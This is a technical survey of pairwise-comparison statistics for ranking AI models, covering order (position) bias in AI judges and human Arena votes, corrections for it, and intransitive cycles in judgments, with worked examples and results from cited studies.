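In 1977 Davidson and Beaver published a version that multiplies instead of adding. If π = exp(s) is an answer's strength, the first answer wins with probability

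γπ(first) / (γπ(first) + π(second))

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *DIAL* that the additive and multiplicative versions are the same model, because adding δ to the first answer's score multiplies its odds of winning by γ = exp(δ). A δ of 0.4 therefore multiplies those odds by 1.49, whatever the score gap. Multiplying the score gap instead would not work, because two answers with equal scores would still each have a 50% chance of winning in either order.

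Fitting δ adds one column to the logistic regression, with a 1 in every row. For a single pair judged many times in both orders, the score gap and δ can be calculated directly from the two win rates. Suppose A beats B 88.1% of the time when A comes first and 50% of the time when A comes second. The log-odds are 2 and 0. The score gap is half their sum and δ is half their difference, so both equal 1.

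Estimating δ doesn't require showing any pair in both orders. If A comes first against B, B first against C, and C first against A, the score gaps cancel and the three log-odds of the first answer winning add up to 3δ. Cai and colleagues give the general condition, which any three models satisfy if each has been compared with the other two. But this estimate relies on the product rule, so other violations of that rule distort it. An evaluator who compares new models only with one fixed baseline, and always shows the new model first, can't separate δ from each new model's lead over the baseline.

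### What happens when the fit ignores order

Suppose A and B are equally strong, δ is 0.4, and A comes first in 70% of their battles. A wins 59.9% of those battles and 40.1% of the others, or 53.9% overall. A fit without an order term puts A about 27 Elo points ahead, nearly four times the gap between first and second place on Arena's November 2026 list. More votes make this false lead look more certain. For close models, the false lead in log-odds is roughly δ times the difference between the shares of battles in which A and B come first, here 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.16.

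Balancing the order removes the false lead but also shrinks the measured gap between the models. If the true gap is 1 in log-odds (174 Elo points) and δ = 1, the better model wins 88.1% of the time when it is shown first and 50% when it is shown second, or 69.0% overall. The log-odds of 69.0% are 0.80, or 139 Elo points, which is a fifth less than the true gap.

Cai and colleagues prove that, for any nonzero δ, averaging win rates over the two orders moves them towards 50% but never past it, so the better model stays ahead. They also prove that the averaged rates almost never follow Bradley–Terry exactly, because score gaps of different sizes shrink by different proportions. With δ = 1, very small gaps keep 79% of their size, a gap of 3 keeps 87%, and no gap shrinks by more than 0.43, or 75 Elo points.

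The resulting misfit is small. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, the averaged win rates are 69.0% for each of those pairs and 84.2% for A over C, compared with 83.3% under the product rule. A developer who cares only about the order of the models can therefore show each pair in both orders equally often and ignore δ, as long as it is constant. δ still matters to anyone who interprets the size of the score gaps or combines judges with different values of δ.

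### A constant lean or a fallback

The order term δ shifts the log-odds by the same amount in every comparison. A judge might instead use position only when it can't tell which answer is better. If δ were 1, both kinds of judge would pick the first of two equally good answers 73.1% of the time. But if one answer were better by 3 in log-odds, a judge with a constant order effect would pick it 98.2% of the time when it was shown first and 88.1% when it was shown second. A judge that could tell the answers apart at that gap, and so ignored position, would pick it 95.3% of the time in either order.

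Studies of AI judges often report that verdicts flip more when the answers are close in quality. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, relays this finding from Shi and colleagues. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) also found that its judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, mostly kept their preferences more often when the two models they were comparing were further apart. Both judges are now old, and GPT-3.5-Turbo was far less consistent than GPT-4-Turbo.

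A constant position bias also produces that pattern, so it doesn't show that judges fall back on position. With δ = 1 and independent verdicts, swapping the order changes the winner 61% of the time for equal answers and 13% of the time at a gap of 3. With no position effect, noise alone changes the winner half the time for equal answers. The flip rate therefore depends on noise and how close the answers are, as well as on position.

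A better measure comes from asking which slot won when the verdict flipped. Let g be the score gap between answers X and Y. A judge picks the first slot twice if X wins from the first slot and Y also wins from the first slot, and the odds of those two events are exp(g + δ) and exp(−g + δ). Multiplying them cancels g:

P(first slot both times) / P(second slot both times) = exp(2δ)

The same argument applied to the verdicts that stay put cancels δ:

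P(X both times) / P(Y both times) = exp(2g)

Both formulas require the two verdicts to be independent once g and δ are known. If the lean is constant, the first ratio is the same for close and distant pairs, but for a fallback judge it moves towards 1 as the gap grows. Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 AI judges, with the answers shown in both orders, which would be enough data to test for this difference.

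### Measured effects in AI judges

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for AI judges, found that judges kept their verdict in 64.8% of comparisons when the order of the two answers was swapped. They chose whichever answer was shown first in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever was shown second in 4.2%. The remaining 16% presumably involve a tie in at least one order. If we treat all the judges as one, the formula above gives a δ of about 0.64, or 111 Elo points. But the judges differ a great deal, and the small models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B had the strongest preference for the answer shown first.

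*BayesJudge* (2026) fitted a separate order term for each of three judges on SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries. All three favoured the summary shown second, but by very different amounts. The last column shows the result of applying the formula above to the counts.

| Judge | First slot both times | Second slot both times | Fitted order term | δ implied by the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
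| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | −0.11 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | −0.57 | −1.16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | −2.35 | −3.3 |

The two columns rank the judges in the same order but give different sizes for the effect. The prior in a Bayesian fit may pull the terms towards zero. The counts exaggerate δ if a judge answers nearly the same way every time it sees the same text, because its two verdicts are then not independent. Even the smaller figure for Claude Haiku 4.5 implies that the second of two equally good summaries wins 91% of the time. Cai and colleagues chose this model as one of five order-sensitive judges for their stress tests.

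Other recent results show smaller order effects. In *PerSo* (2026), a test of how models judge real attempts at persuasion, the order was random and 12 of 15 models picked the first option between 45% and 58% of the time. Gemma-27B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the second option 60% to 65.5% of the time. Real differences between the options pull the share towards 50%, so a 65.5% share implies a δ of at least 0.64 in size, and a near-even share is weaker evidence of a fair judge than it looks.

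Position also matters in longer lists. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) had AI judges rank five answers at a time, 15,000 times. The share of first-place rankings ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on the position in which an answer was shown, compared with the 20% expected if position had no effect.

The same model can favor the first answer in one test and the second in another. GPT-4o-mini strongly preferred the second summary on SummEval, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it chose the first answer in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did the same on 17 of 29, which is compatible with chance. With so few questions, the answers shown first may also have been somewhat better.

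The criterion seems to matter too. Ke, George and colleagues (2025), in *BIODISCO*, asked an AI judge to compare biomedical hypotheses on four criteria and fitted a Bradley–Terry model with an order term to each:

| Criterion | δ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Verifiability | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Relevance | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Significance | 0.07 | 0.24 |

Two of these four terms are clearly above zero, but no pair differs by as much as two standard errors if the estimates are independent. Ke and colleagues also counted ties as half wins, which shrinks both δ and the score gaps. In *PRIMEAPE*, relevance had the strongest position effect and naturalness the weakest, so there is no sign yet that criteria rank the same way across tasks.

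The effect can change between runs. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyzed 27 runs in which AI models chose between texts shown in both orders. Position determined the choice for 8% to 84% of the items in a run, with a median of 40%. When GPT-3.5 took the same test twice on the same day, it chose the film text shown first 11% of the time in one run and 49% in the other.

### A rival model that counts errors

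*Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison* (Li, 2025) explains inconsistent verdicts differently. It assumes that the texts have a true order and that each verdict is wrong with the same probability ε, however close the two texts are. A second version of the model allows one error rate when the better text comes first and another when it comes second.

Li had six AI models compare 100 texts of each of five types, showing them every pair in both orders. A text gains a point for each opponent it beats in both orders and loses a point for each opponent that beats it in both. Its score doesn't change if the verdict flips with the order. Without errors, the totals for N texts would be N − 1, N − 3 and so on down to 1 − N. Li measured how far the real totals were from that sequence, then found the value of ε that put simulated totals equally far from it.

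When GPT-4.1 mini judged short poems, the best-fitting error rate ε was 13.0%. Fitting a separate rate for each order gave 15.5% when the better poem came first and 10.0% when it came second, a modest bias towards the poem shown second. On meaningful texts, the two rates were usually close. They were highest, between 20% and 50%, for paragraphs of random or invented words, where no text is really better.

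Li also fitted a Bradley–Terry model with a shift in the log-odds and concluded that the error model gives more coherent estimates. This comparison provides little evidence about the order term. Li chose the shift by searching between 0 and 0.5 for the value that made the spread of the scores smallest or largest, rather than by maximum likelihood, and many of the estimates were at the edge of that range. The shift is also in log-odds, so there is no reason to expect it to equal an error rate.

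The error model predicts too few flipped verdicts. In the model, a verdict flips when exactly one of the two judgments is wrong, which happens with probability 2ε(1 − ε). At ε = 13%, the predicted flip rate is 23%, but 39% of the poem verdicts flipped. Using the two separate error rates gives almost the same prediction, 22%. Li also reports flip rates more than 2.9 times ε wherever ε was below 20%, and the model's ratio can't exceed 2.

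A likely reason is that errors cluster in close pairs. Flips between neighbors in the ranking barely change the totals, so a method based on totals gives a low error rate even when flips are common. Under Bradley–Terry, errors are already more frequent for close pairs.

### Position effects in human votes

The evidence on people is weaker. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a human-labeled dataset for training reward models, reports that annotators preferred the second response 5.1 percentage points more often than the first. If every annotation names a winner, that corresponds to a δ of about −0.10, or 18 Elo points. However, stronger models may have written the second response more often, so the gap may not be a position effect. This problem is worse in *PerSo*, because the correct option was usually second in the examples its human annotators saw.

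A cleaner design shows people each pair in both orders. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) did this with 15 pairs of answers for each of 25 instructions, and measured the share of pairs on which an annotator's choice showed a bias. That share can include careless clicks, so inferring anything about δ also requires separate counts for the two slots.

The size of the left–right effect in Arena's votes is not well documented. Arena's fit now includes a term for the left-hand answer, but most outside analyses ignore which side each answer was on or shuffle the sides. The public logs record which model was on which side, so δ would be easy to fit. With the 1.14 million decisive votes in the 2024 analysis of related models, the standard error of δ would be about a third of an Elo point if the votes were independent.

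A δ of 0.10 would hardly affect Arena's scores if the site assigns sides at random. A model with 5,000 battles would typically be on the left in 49.3% to 50.7% of them, which would move its score by about a quarter of a point. Small gaps between models' scores would shrink by 0.25%. The effect would still be large enough for Bradley–Terry to fail the order-sensitive test of fit described earlier.

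### What the remedies do to the scores

The common remedies give different results even when they all work as intended. The table uses the earlier pair, with a true gap of 174 Elo points and δ = 1, and assumes that the two verdicts on a pair are independent.

| Remedy | Judgments per pair | Fitted gap (Elo points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1 | 139 |
| Both orders, win rates averaged | 2 | 139 |
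| Both orders, flipped verdicts count as half wins | 2 | 139 |
| Both orders, flipped verdicts discarded | 2 | 347 |
| Order term fitted | 1 or 2 | 174 |

Showing the answers in random order requires only one judgment per pair, so a fixed budget covers twice as many prompts as judging both orders. Some imbalance remains by chance, but it fades as the number of comparisons grows. Judging both orders balances every pair exactly. It can also help with stronger judges, since Xu and colleagues found that it produced fewer apparent cycles than random order did with GPT-4-Turbo.

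Many AI judges can report a probability instead of just a verdict. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) averages the probabilities that the judge gives an answer when it appears first and when it appears second. This still shrinks the estimated gaps between answers. Averaging the log-odds would not, because the position effects, +δ and −δ, would cancel exactly.

Some evaluators count a win only if the same response wins in both orders. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026) does this and records every other result as a tie. The effect on the scores depends on how the ties are handled. Counting them as half wins is the same as averaging the two orders. Dropping them doubles the gap g, because the odds among the remaining verdicts are exp(2g). Davidson's tie model also doubles it. In the example, the better model's win rate becomes 88.1%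 instead of 73.1%. Halving the fitted gap would correct this if the two verdicts are independent.

The effect of answer order is large in real data. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, dropping the items where the preferred answer depended on which was shown first changed results by 14.5 percentage points on average and by as much as 42.4.

Discarding verdicts that flip when the answer order is reversed removes unreliable judgments but leaves many wrong ones. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench, where every pair has a reference verdict. A single judgment matched the reference on 60–69% of the pairs that didn't flip, so judges often got a pair wrong in both orders. On pairs that did flip, the match rate was 47–51%, which is close to 50% almost by construction because exactly one of two opposite verdicts must be right. The paper also predicts flips from a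 judge's internal activations after one judgment, which might let evaluators run the second judgment only on doubtful pairs.

Fitting δ is the only remedy in the table that recovers the true gap directly, and it also works when the orders are unbalanced. Cai and colleagues tested this with five order-sensitive judges on three sets of human preferences, including Arena votes. When only 5% of the comparisons had their order swapped, a pooled fit that ignored order became much worse at predicting held-out human votes. Fits with a separate δ for each judge stayed stable, even after they added eight artificial judges that chose only by position.

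Each judge needs a separate δ because the biases of a judge that favors the first slot and one that favors the second can cancel in a shared δ, even though both still shrink the score gaps. The model also assumes that each judge's δ is the same for every pair. Cai and colleagues tested this assumption in simulations by fitting a constant δ when the true value varied randomly across pairs with a standard deviation of 1. Agreement between the fitted and true rankings (1 is perfect) fell from about 0.97 to 0.93, which was still better than ignoring order. A fallback judge would be harder to correct because its δ would depend on the score gap, so a constant would be too small for close pairs and too large for distant ones.

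No correction can recover the information lost when a judge strongly favors one position. Claude Haiku 4.5, with a fitted δ of −2.35, picks the answer shown second so often that each verdict provides only about 32% as much information about a small quality gap as a verdict from an unbiased judge. Measuring the gap equally well would take roughly three times as many verdicts.

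## Cycles in human votes and in AI judgments

If voters prefer model A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can describe their votes, even with a different link curve or an extra term for ties or order. AI judges produce such cycles among answers to the same prompt, usually in a few percent of triples. Most of these cycles look like noise between answers of similar quality, and they nearly vanish when researchers average a judge's verdicts over many prompts. Human votes on Arena violate the product rule, but no analysis has established a cycle among the models.

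### Three meanings of "intransitive"

The word "intransitive" can mean a failure of the product rule, a true majority cycle, or a cycle that appears by chance in a sample of votes. Only a true majority cycle makes a ranking impossible.

*Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (Spearing, Tawn and colleagues, 2023) defines intransitivity most broadly, as a pair's true log-odds minus the log-odds that Bradley–Terry predicts. In the earlier four-model table, A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, so Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C 77.8% of the time. If A beat C only 65% of the time, the difference in log-odds would be −0.63. The pair would then count as intransitive, even though the order would still be clear because A would usually beat both B and C, and B would usually beat C.

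For a true majority cycle, Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of Efron's dice:

- Die A has four 4s and two 0s.
- Die B has six 3s.
- Die C has two 6s and four 2s.
- Die D has three 5s and three 1s.

Die A beats die B whenever A rolls a 4, which happens two-thirds of the time. B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A at the same rate. More rolls only make the cycle clearer. If every pair were rolled equally often, Bradley–Terry would put all four dice within about 20 Elo points of one another and predict a nearly even contest for every pair.

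Uneven matchmaking can make Bradley–Terry produce a false ranking from a cycle. In Spearing and colleagues' example, one player always picks rock, another paper and the third scissors. If rock meets scissors more often than the other pairs meet, Bradley–Terry ranks rock first.

A cycle in a sample of votes may be due to chance. If three models are exactly equal, each of the three pairwise results is equally likely to go either way, which gives eight equally likely outcomes. Two of the eight are cycles, so a cycle appears a quarter of the time. Collecting more votes doesn't change this, because each model in a pair is still equally likely to win the majority.

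Models that differ slightly produce false cycles too, though more votes make them rarer. Suppose A beats B 52% of the time and B beats C 52% of the time, so that A beats C 54% of the time under the product rule. The sample majorities then form a cycle about 18% of the time with 101 votes per pair, and about 1.5% of the time with 1,001.

### Counting cycles

The usual count goes back to Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith in 1940. In any triple that isn't a cycle, exactly one item beats both of the others. If each pair of n items has one winner and item i beats wᵢ others, the number of cycles is therefore

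T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ wᵢ(wᵢ − 1)/2

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) use this count, T, in *Can LLMs Rank?* to measure how consistent an AI judge is. They divide T by its largest possible value and subtract the result from 1, so a judge with no cycles scores 1. The largest possible value is 20 of the 56 triples for eight items, and it approaches a quarter of all triples as the number of items grows. Coin flips also produce cycles in a quarter of triples on average, so a random judge scores close to zero when there are many items.

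The number of cycles is a poor measure of how far the results are from a ranking. In a perfect ranking of ten items, reversing the result between first and last creates eight cycles, while reversing one between neighbors creates none because the two trade places. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) point out in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* that such counts needn't rise with the distance from a transitive order.

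A lack of cycles also says little about accuracy. A judge that always picks the longer answer never produces a cycle.

### Splitting the log-odds

The Hodge decomposition measures departures from the product rule without counting cycles. It splits the observed log-odds of each pair into a score gap and a remainder:

ln [ P(i beats j) / P(j beats i) ] = (sᵢ − sⱼ) + cᵢⱼ

The scores minimize the sum of the squared remainders, with each pair weighted by its number of votes. The weighted sums of squares of the two parts then add up to that of the whole, so each part has a well-defined share of the total.

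For three models with equal numbers of votes per pair, each pair's remainder is one third of the sum of the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. Throughout the table, A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time.

| A over C | Log-odds around the loop | Cyclic share of the squared log-odds | Majority cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77.8% | 0 | 0% | No |
| 65% | 0.63 | 11% | No |
| 45% | 1.45 | 76% | Yes |

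The remainder measures how badly the product rule fails. Mathematicians call it "cyclic", but it can be well above zero even when there is no cycle, as the 65% row shows.

Xing proves that, near even odds, ignoring the remainder raises the log loss by about an eighth of the remainder's weighted mean square. For the Arena votes described earlier, this rule gives an increase of 0.0038 bits per vote. The gap in log loss between the observed win rates and the best-fitting scores was 0.0034 bits, before any correction for noise.

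Checking triangles is not enough when some pairs never meet. If A meets B, B meets C, C meets D and D meets A, but A never meets C and B never meets D, there is no triangle to check, yet the log-odds around the loop of four can fail to sum to zero. Xing's remainder includes such loops. Some models built to represent cycles, such as the one in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), are based on the same kind of split.

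### Testing for cycles, and for their absence

Kendall and Smith's test compares the number of cycles with the distribution that coin flips would produce. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) recounts that they worked out the first four moments of that distribution and that Moran later showed it approaches a normal curve. But *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) finds that the test has little power to detect departures from a score model and doesn't suit large sets of items in which few pairs are compared.

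Later tests usually take transitivity as the null hypothesis. They can reveal a cycle, but failing to reject the null doesn't show that the preferences are transitive, especially with only a handful of votes, when a test will almost never reject it.

Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, swaps the hypotheses. The null is now that weak stochastic transitivity fails somewhere, so rejecting it is positive evidence that a ranking exists. With n votes for every pair, the test works as follows:

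1. For three models, take the observed shares of votes for A over B, B over C and C over A. A violation in one direction requires true rates of at least 50% for all three, and a violation in the other direction requires at most 50% for all three.
2. For each direction, find the shares on the wrong side of 50%. Each such share r adds 2n [r ln 2r + (1 − r) ln 2(1 − r)], which measures how strongly the votes for that pair speak against an even split.
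3. Keep the smaller of the two totals, since it belongs to the violation that is harder to rule out.
4. Repeat for every triple. The test statistic is the smallest value found, and a value above 4.23 rejects the null at the 5% level.

Suppose each pair has 200 votes, and A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 58% and A beats C 65%. A cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A would require C to win at least half its votes against A, which gives 18.3. The opposite cycle would require B to win at least half its votes against A, and C at least half against B, which gives 8.1 + 5.1 = 13.2. The statistic is the smaller of the two values, 13.2, which is well above 4.23, so these votes support a ranking.

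If the shares are 52%, 52% and 54%, the statistic is only 0.64. The usual test wouldn't reject transitivity either, so these votes are compatible with both a ranking and a cycle. With the same shares, the statistic would pass 4.23 at about 1,320 votes per pair.

The threshold comes from the null case that is hardest to distinguish from transitivity. In that case, A and B are exactly even, B and C are exactly even, and C always beats A. Each even pair lands on the misleading side of 50% half the time, which gives a false positive rate of

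½ P(χ²₁ > c) + ¼ P(χ²₂ > c)

where χ²₁ and χ²₂ are chi-square variables with one and two degrees of freedom. The rate is 5% at c = 4.23 and 1% at c = 7.29. Toyoda proves that the threshold stays the same however many models there are. Tests that search many triples for a cycle normally need a stricter threshold, because one of them may show a cycle by luck. Here every triple has to pass, so extra triples make a false positive no more likely.

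The test requires the same number of votes for every pair, which Arena's data does not have, and Toyoda leaves unequal counts and missing pairs to future work. An analyst could choose models that have all been compared with one another and discard votes at random until the counts match, but closely rated models would still be a problem. The top models on Arena's November 2026 list are about 2.4 Elo points apart on average. For three neighboring models with that spacing, it would typically take about 43,000 votes per pair for the statistic to reach 4.23. Arena's 9.2 million votes would come to about 100 per pair if spread evenly.

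Okahara and colleagues' method allows different numbers of votes per pair. It uses a Bayesian model that pulls the cyclic remainders towards zero unless the data support them. The model is then used to calculate the probability that the win rates satisfy strong, moderate or weak transitivity, or none of these. So far they have applied it to dominance contests between animals.

### GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges

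Xu and colleagues made the most detailed study of cycles in AI judgments. They had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare 20 models' answers to the 805 instructions in the AlpacaEval benchmark. The judges saw each pair of answers in both orders, twice per order, and the researchers averaged the probability the judge gave each answer.

One of the paper's two measures of intransitivity is the percentage of instructions on which the three verdicts for a triple of models don't fit any ranking. A win probability between 47.5% and 52.5% counts as a tie. Each of the three pairs can end in a win, a tie or a loss, which makes 27 combinations. Thirteen fit a ranking with ties, and the other 14 count as violations. Only two of the 14 are full cycles. The other 12 include rating A equal to B and B equal to C but preferring A to C, which may just mean that the judge detects large differences and misses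 small ones.

This percentage counts slight and complete reversals equally. If a judge is certain that A beats B and B beats C, a 49% probability for A over C counts as a violation just as 0% does. The other measure, soft non-transitivity deviation, uses the size of the probabilities. It predicts each pair's probability from the other two pairs with the product rule, then averages the gap between the predicted probability and the judge's. A score of zero means the judge's probabilities fit Bradley–Terry exactly.

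Xu and colleagues picked one triple of models for each of four combinations of quality gaps. The table gives the percentage of violations with and without the tie band. Without the band, nearly all remaining violations are full cycles.

| Gap from A to B | Gap from B to C | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, no tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no tie band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
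| Large | Large | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| Large | Small | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Small | Large | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| Small | Small | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when all three models were close in quality, as expected from noise. A single triple per row is weak evidence, but Xu and colleagues found the same pattern across all triples of the 20 models. Even among close models, full cycles were much rarer than the 25% that coin flips would produce.

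GPT-3.5-Turbo looks much less transitive than GPT-4-Turbo when ties count, but no less transitive overall when they don't. Its verdicts depended so heavily on the order of the answers that averaging both orders often gave about 50%, and the resulting ties broke transitivity. Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases, such as a bias toward longer answers, decided its verdicts outside the tie band. A fixed bias produces a consistent ranking, whether or not the ranking is right. On the soft measure, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored about 0.26 in all four rows, compared with 0.11 to 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo, so it departed further from the product rule even though it rarely produced a cycle.

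### Position bias and prompts

To find out how much position matters, Xu and colleagues swapped the order of the responses and separated the instructions where all three verdicts stayed the same from those where at least one changed. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, at least one changed on over 96% of instructions.

For GPT-4-Turbo and the three close models, all the verdicts were the same in both orders on 217 instructions, and only one of those instructions had a violation. The other 588 had 67 violations, or 11%. Violations were also more common when the judge's probabilities changed more between the two orders.

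They conclude that position bias is a major cause but not the only one, and that a judge may also apply criteria that shift from pair to pair, as in rock-paper-scissors. One case in 217 is weak support for the second cause. The comparison may also overstate the role of position, because verdicts stay the same after the answers are swapped mainly when one answer is clearly better, and random errors are also rarer in those cases.

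Changing the prompt did not solve the problem. Xu and colleagues tried six prompts on the three close models, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. A checklist is a set of yes-or-no questions that GPT-4-Turbo wrote beforehand about the instruction.

| Prompt | Instructions with no flipped verdict | Violations, with tie band | Violations, no tie band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 217 | 68 | 23 |
| Verdict with checklist | 227 | 64 | 23 |
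| Reasoning first | 301 | 153 | 47 |
| Reasoning first, with checklist | 268 | 177 | 52 |
| Reasoning first, ties allowed | 210 | 144 | 92 |
| Reasoning first, with checklist, ties allowed | 181 | 193 | 139 |

The checklist alone made almost no difference. Asking the judge to reason first made its verdicts less dependent on order but more than doubled the violations. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning brings out the judge's own shifting criteria. It may also be that a judge gives more confident verdicts after writing out an argument, so opposite verdicts in the two orders average to about 50% and become ties.

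Cycles were much rarer between whole models than between individual answers. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions, none of the 1,140 triples of models formed a cycle. When they used a random order and a single judgment per pair, they found one: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. This cycle didn't appear in the fuller data, so it was probably noise.

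Small failures of the product rule remained. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so under the rule GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. If the 805 instructions acted like independent votes, the difference would be about one and a half standard errors, so chance could explain it.

### Cycle rates in other judges

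In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) looked for cycles in judgments of 30 news articles from SummEval, each with eight machine-written summaries. Four LLM judges compared every pair of summaries for each article three times on each of four criteria. Across judges and criteria, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples of summaries formed cycles, but 33% to 67% of articles had at least one.

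Only 2.2% of Qwen2.5-72B's triples on coherence were cyclic, yet 50% of documents had at least one cycle. Gupta and Kumar argue that the low average hides widespread inconsistency, but much of the gap arises because each document has so many triples. Eight summaries make 56 triples, so a 2.2% rate means about 1.2 cycles per document. If those cycles fell on triples at random, about 71% of documents would have at least one. The actual cycles were concentrated in fewer documents, partly because one surprising verdict between a good summary and a bad one creates several cycles at once.

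Judges did fail completely on some documents. On the worst one, Mistral Small's verdicts on coherence formed 17 cycles, more than the 14 that coin flips would produce on average and close to the maximum of 20. Presentation order may have contributed, since three judgments per pair can't be split evenly between two orders.

These cycles again appear to come from noise in comparing similar answers. When Llama 3.1 70B compared summaries, its judgments formed cycles in 0.8% of triples for coherence but 3.3% for fluency, where nearly all the summaries are good. Gupta and Kumar also looked for the ranking that contradicted the fewest judgments, but overall it agreed with human rankings no better than the Bradley–Terry ranking did.

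*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, reports violation rates for somewhat newer judges: 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. These look higher than Gupta and Kumar's rates, but a smaller denominator may explain most of the difference, because the dataset's test excludes triples in which the first two verdicts already rule out a cycle, such as B beating both A and C.

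Suppose a triple is testable only when its first two verdicts form a chain, and the labels A, B and C are random. Every cycle is then testable, but only a third of the transitive triples are. If cycles make up a share c of all triples, the reported rate is 3c/(1 + 2c), so a judge that flipped coins would get a reported rate of 50%. Under these assumptions, the three judges produced cycles in about 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all triples, which is close to Gupta and Kumar's range. None of these judges is among the strongest current models, for which cycle rates are still missing.

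Other measures give much larger numbers. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports non-transitivity of 67.96% for Qwen2.5-Max. This is the share of answers that belong to a group of three or more in which you can get from any answer to any other by following arrows. An arrow runs from the worse answer to the better one, or in both directions if the verdict flips when the order of the answers changes. The measure excludes groups that consist entirely of ties.

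A single verdict can raise this measure to its maximum. Their test set had seven answers per question. If a judge ranked all seven consistently except that the worst beat the best, all seven would belong to one group and the rate would be 100%, although only 5 of the 35 triples (14%) would be cycles. *TrustJudge* (2025) uses another measure, the share of subsets of a given size that contain a violation. This share rises with subset size because larger subsets contain more triples. A subset of five answers, for example, contains ten.

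Yu and colleagues used their graphs to clean training data for AI judges. Within each tangled group, they ranked the answers by number of wins and discarded the verdicts that disagreed with that ranking, which left about 80% of the data. A judge based on Qwen2.5-7B had a non-transitivity rate of 64.28% when trained on the raw data and 50.50% when trained on the cleaned data. Discarding 20% of the verdicts at random gave roughly the same rate as the raw data.

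The cleaned judge was more consistent, but its agreement with human annotators rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%, too small a change to distinguish from chance on about 650 questions. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) also filters AI judgments on the assumption that cycles are mostly random errors, but notes that some may be real, for instance when one answer is more accurate and another more creative.

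Pokharel and colleagues tested whether cycle rates fall as the number of items, n, grows. In a Bradley–Terry model with evenly spaced scores, the cycle rate falls in proportion to 1/n² because each new item extends the range of scores and most triples come to include a wide gap. The researchers had three small AI models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, decide which of two people should get housing help or emergency care first. The cycle rate stayed about the same as the number of people grew, which the researchers contrast with the Bradley–Terry prediction.

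But the smaller groups consisted of people drawn at random from the full set. A random triple from such a group is also a random triple from the full set, so the expected cycle rate is the same at every group size, whatever noise model the judge follows. The flat rate is therefore no evidence against Bradley–Terry.

### Human preferences

Psychologists have argued about cycles in human choices for decades. In 1969, Amos Tversky offered people a series of gambles in which the prize fell slightly as the chance of winning rose. Some people chose the larger prize between neighboring gambles but the better chance between the two ends of the series, which completed a cycle. In 2010 and 2011, Michel Regenwetter and colleagues reanalyzed data from Tversky's study and more than 20 others. They found that much of the data was consistent with people whose preferences are transitive on every trial but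 change between trials. For example, someone who is equally likely to hold the orders ABC, BCA and CAB will choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and will choose B over C and C over A just as often. Pooling the votes of different people can produce the same pattern.

The most direct test for chatbots is Xing's analysis of Arena votes, which found a larger cyclic remainder than chance would explain. The log-odds could break the product rule in 43 independent ways, so chance alone would give a likelihood-ratio statistic of about 43. The observed statistic was 70.6 (p = 0.007).

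The result held when Xing required at least 200 votes per pair (p = 0.008) but weakened when the minimum was 50 (p = 0.046). It also weakened when Xing counted ties as half wins, and weakened further when Xing lowered the minimum as well.

Even if the excess is real, it doesn't show that Arena's models form a majority cycle. The remainder was 4.2% of the squared log-odds, less than the 11% in the earlier example, which had no cycle. The largest total around any triangle was about three standard errors from zero, which is not unusual among so many triangles. Votes between related models are also more decisive, which produces a remainder even without a cycle. Tests on larger Arena datasets also give little sign of cycles, since flexible statistical models that can represent them predict new votes barely better than Bradley–Terry.

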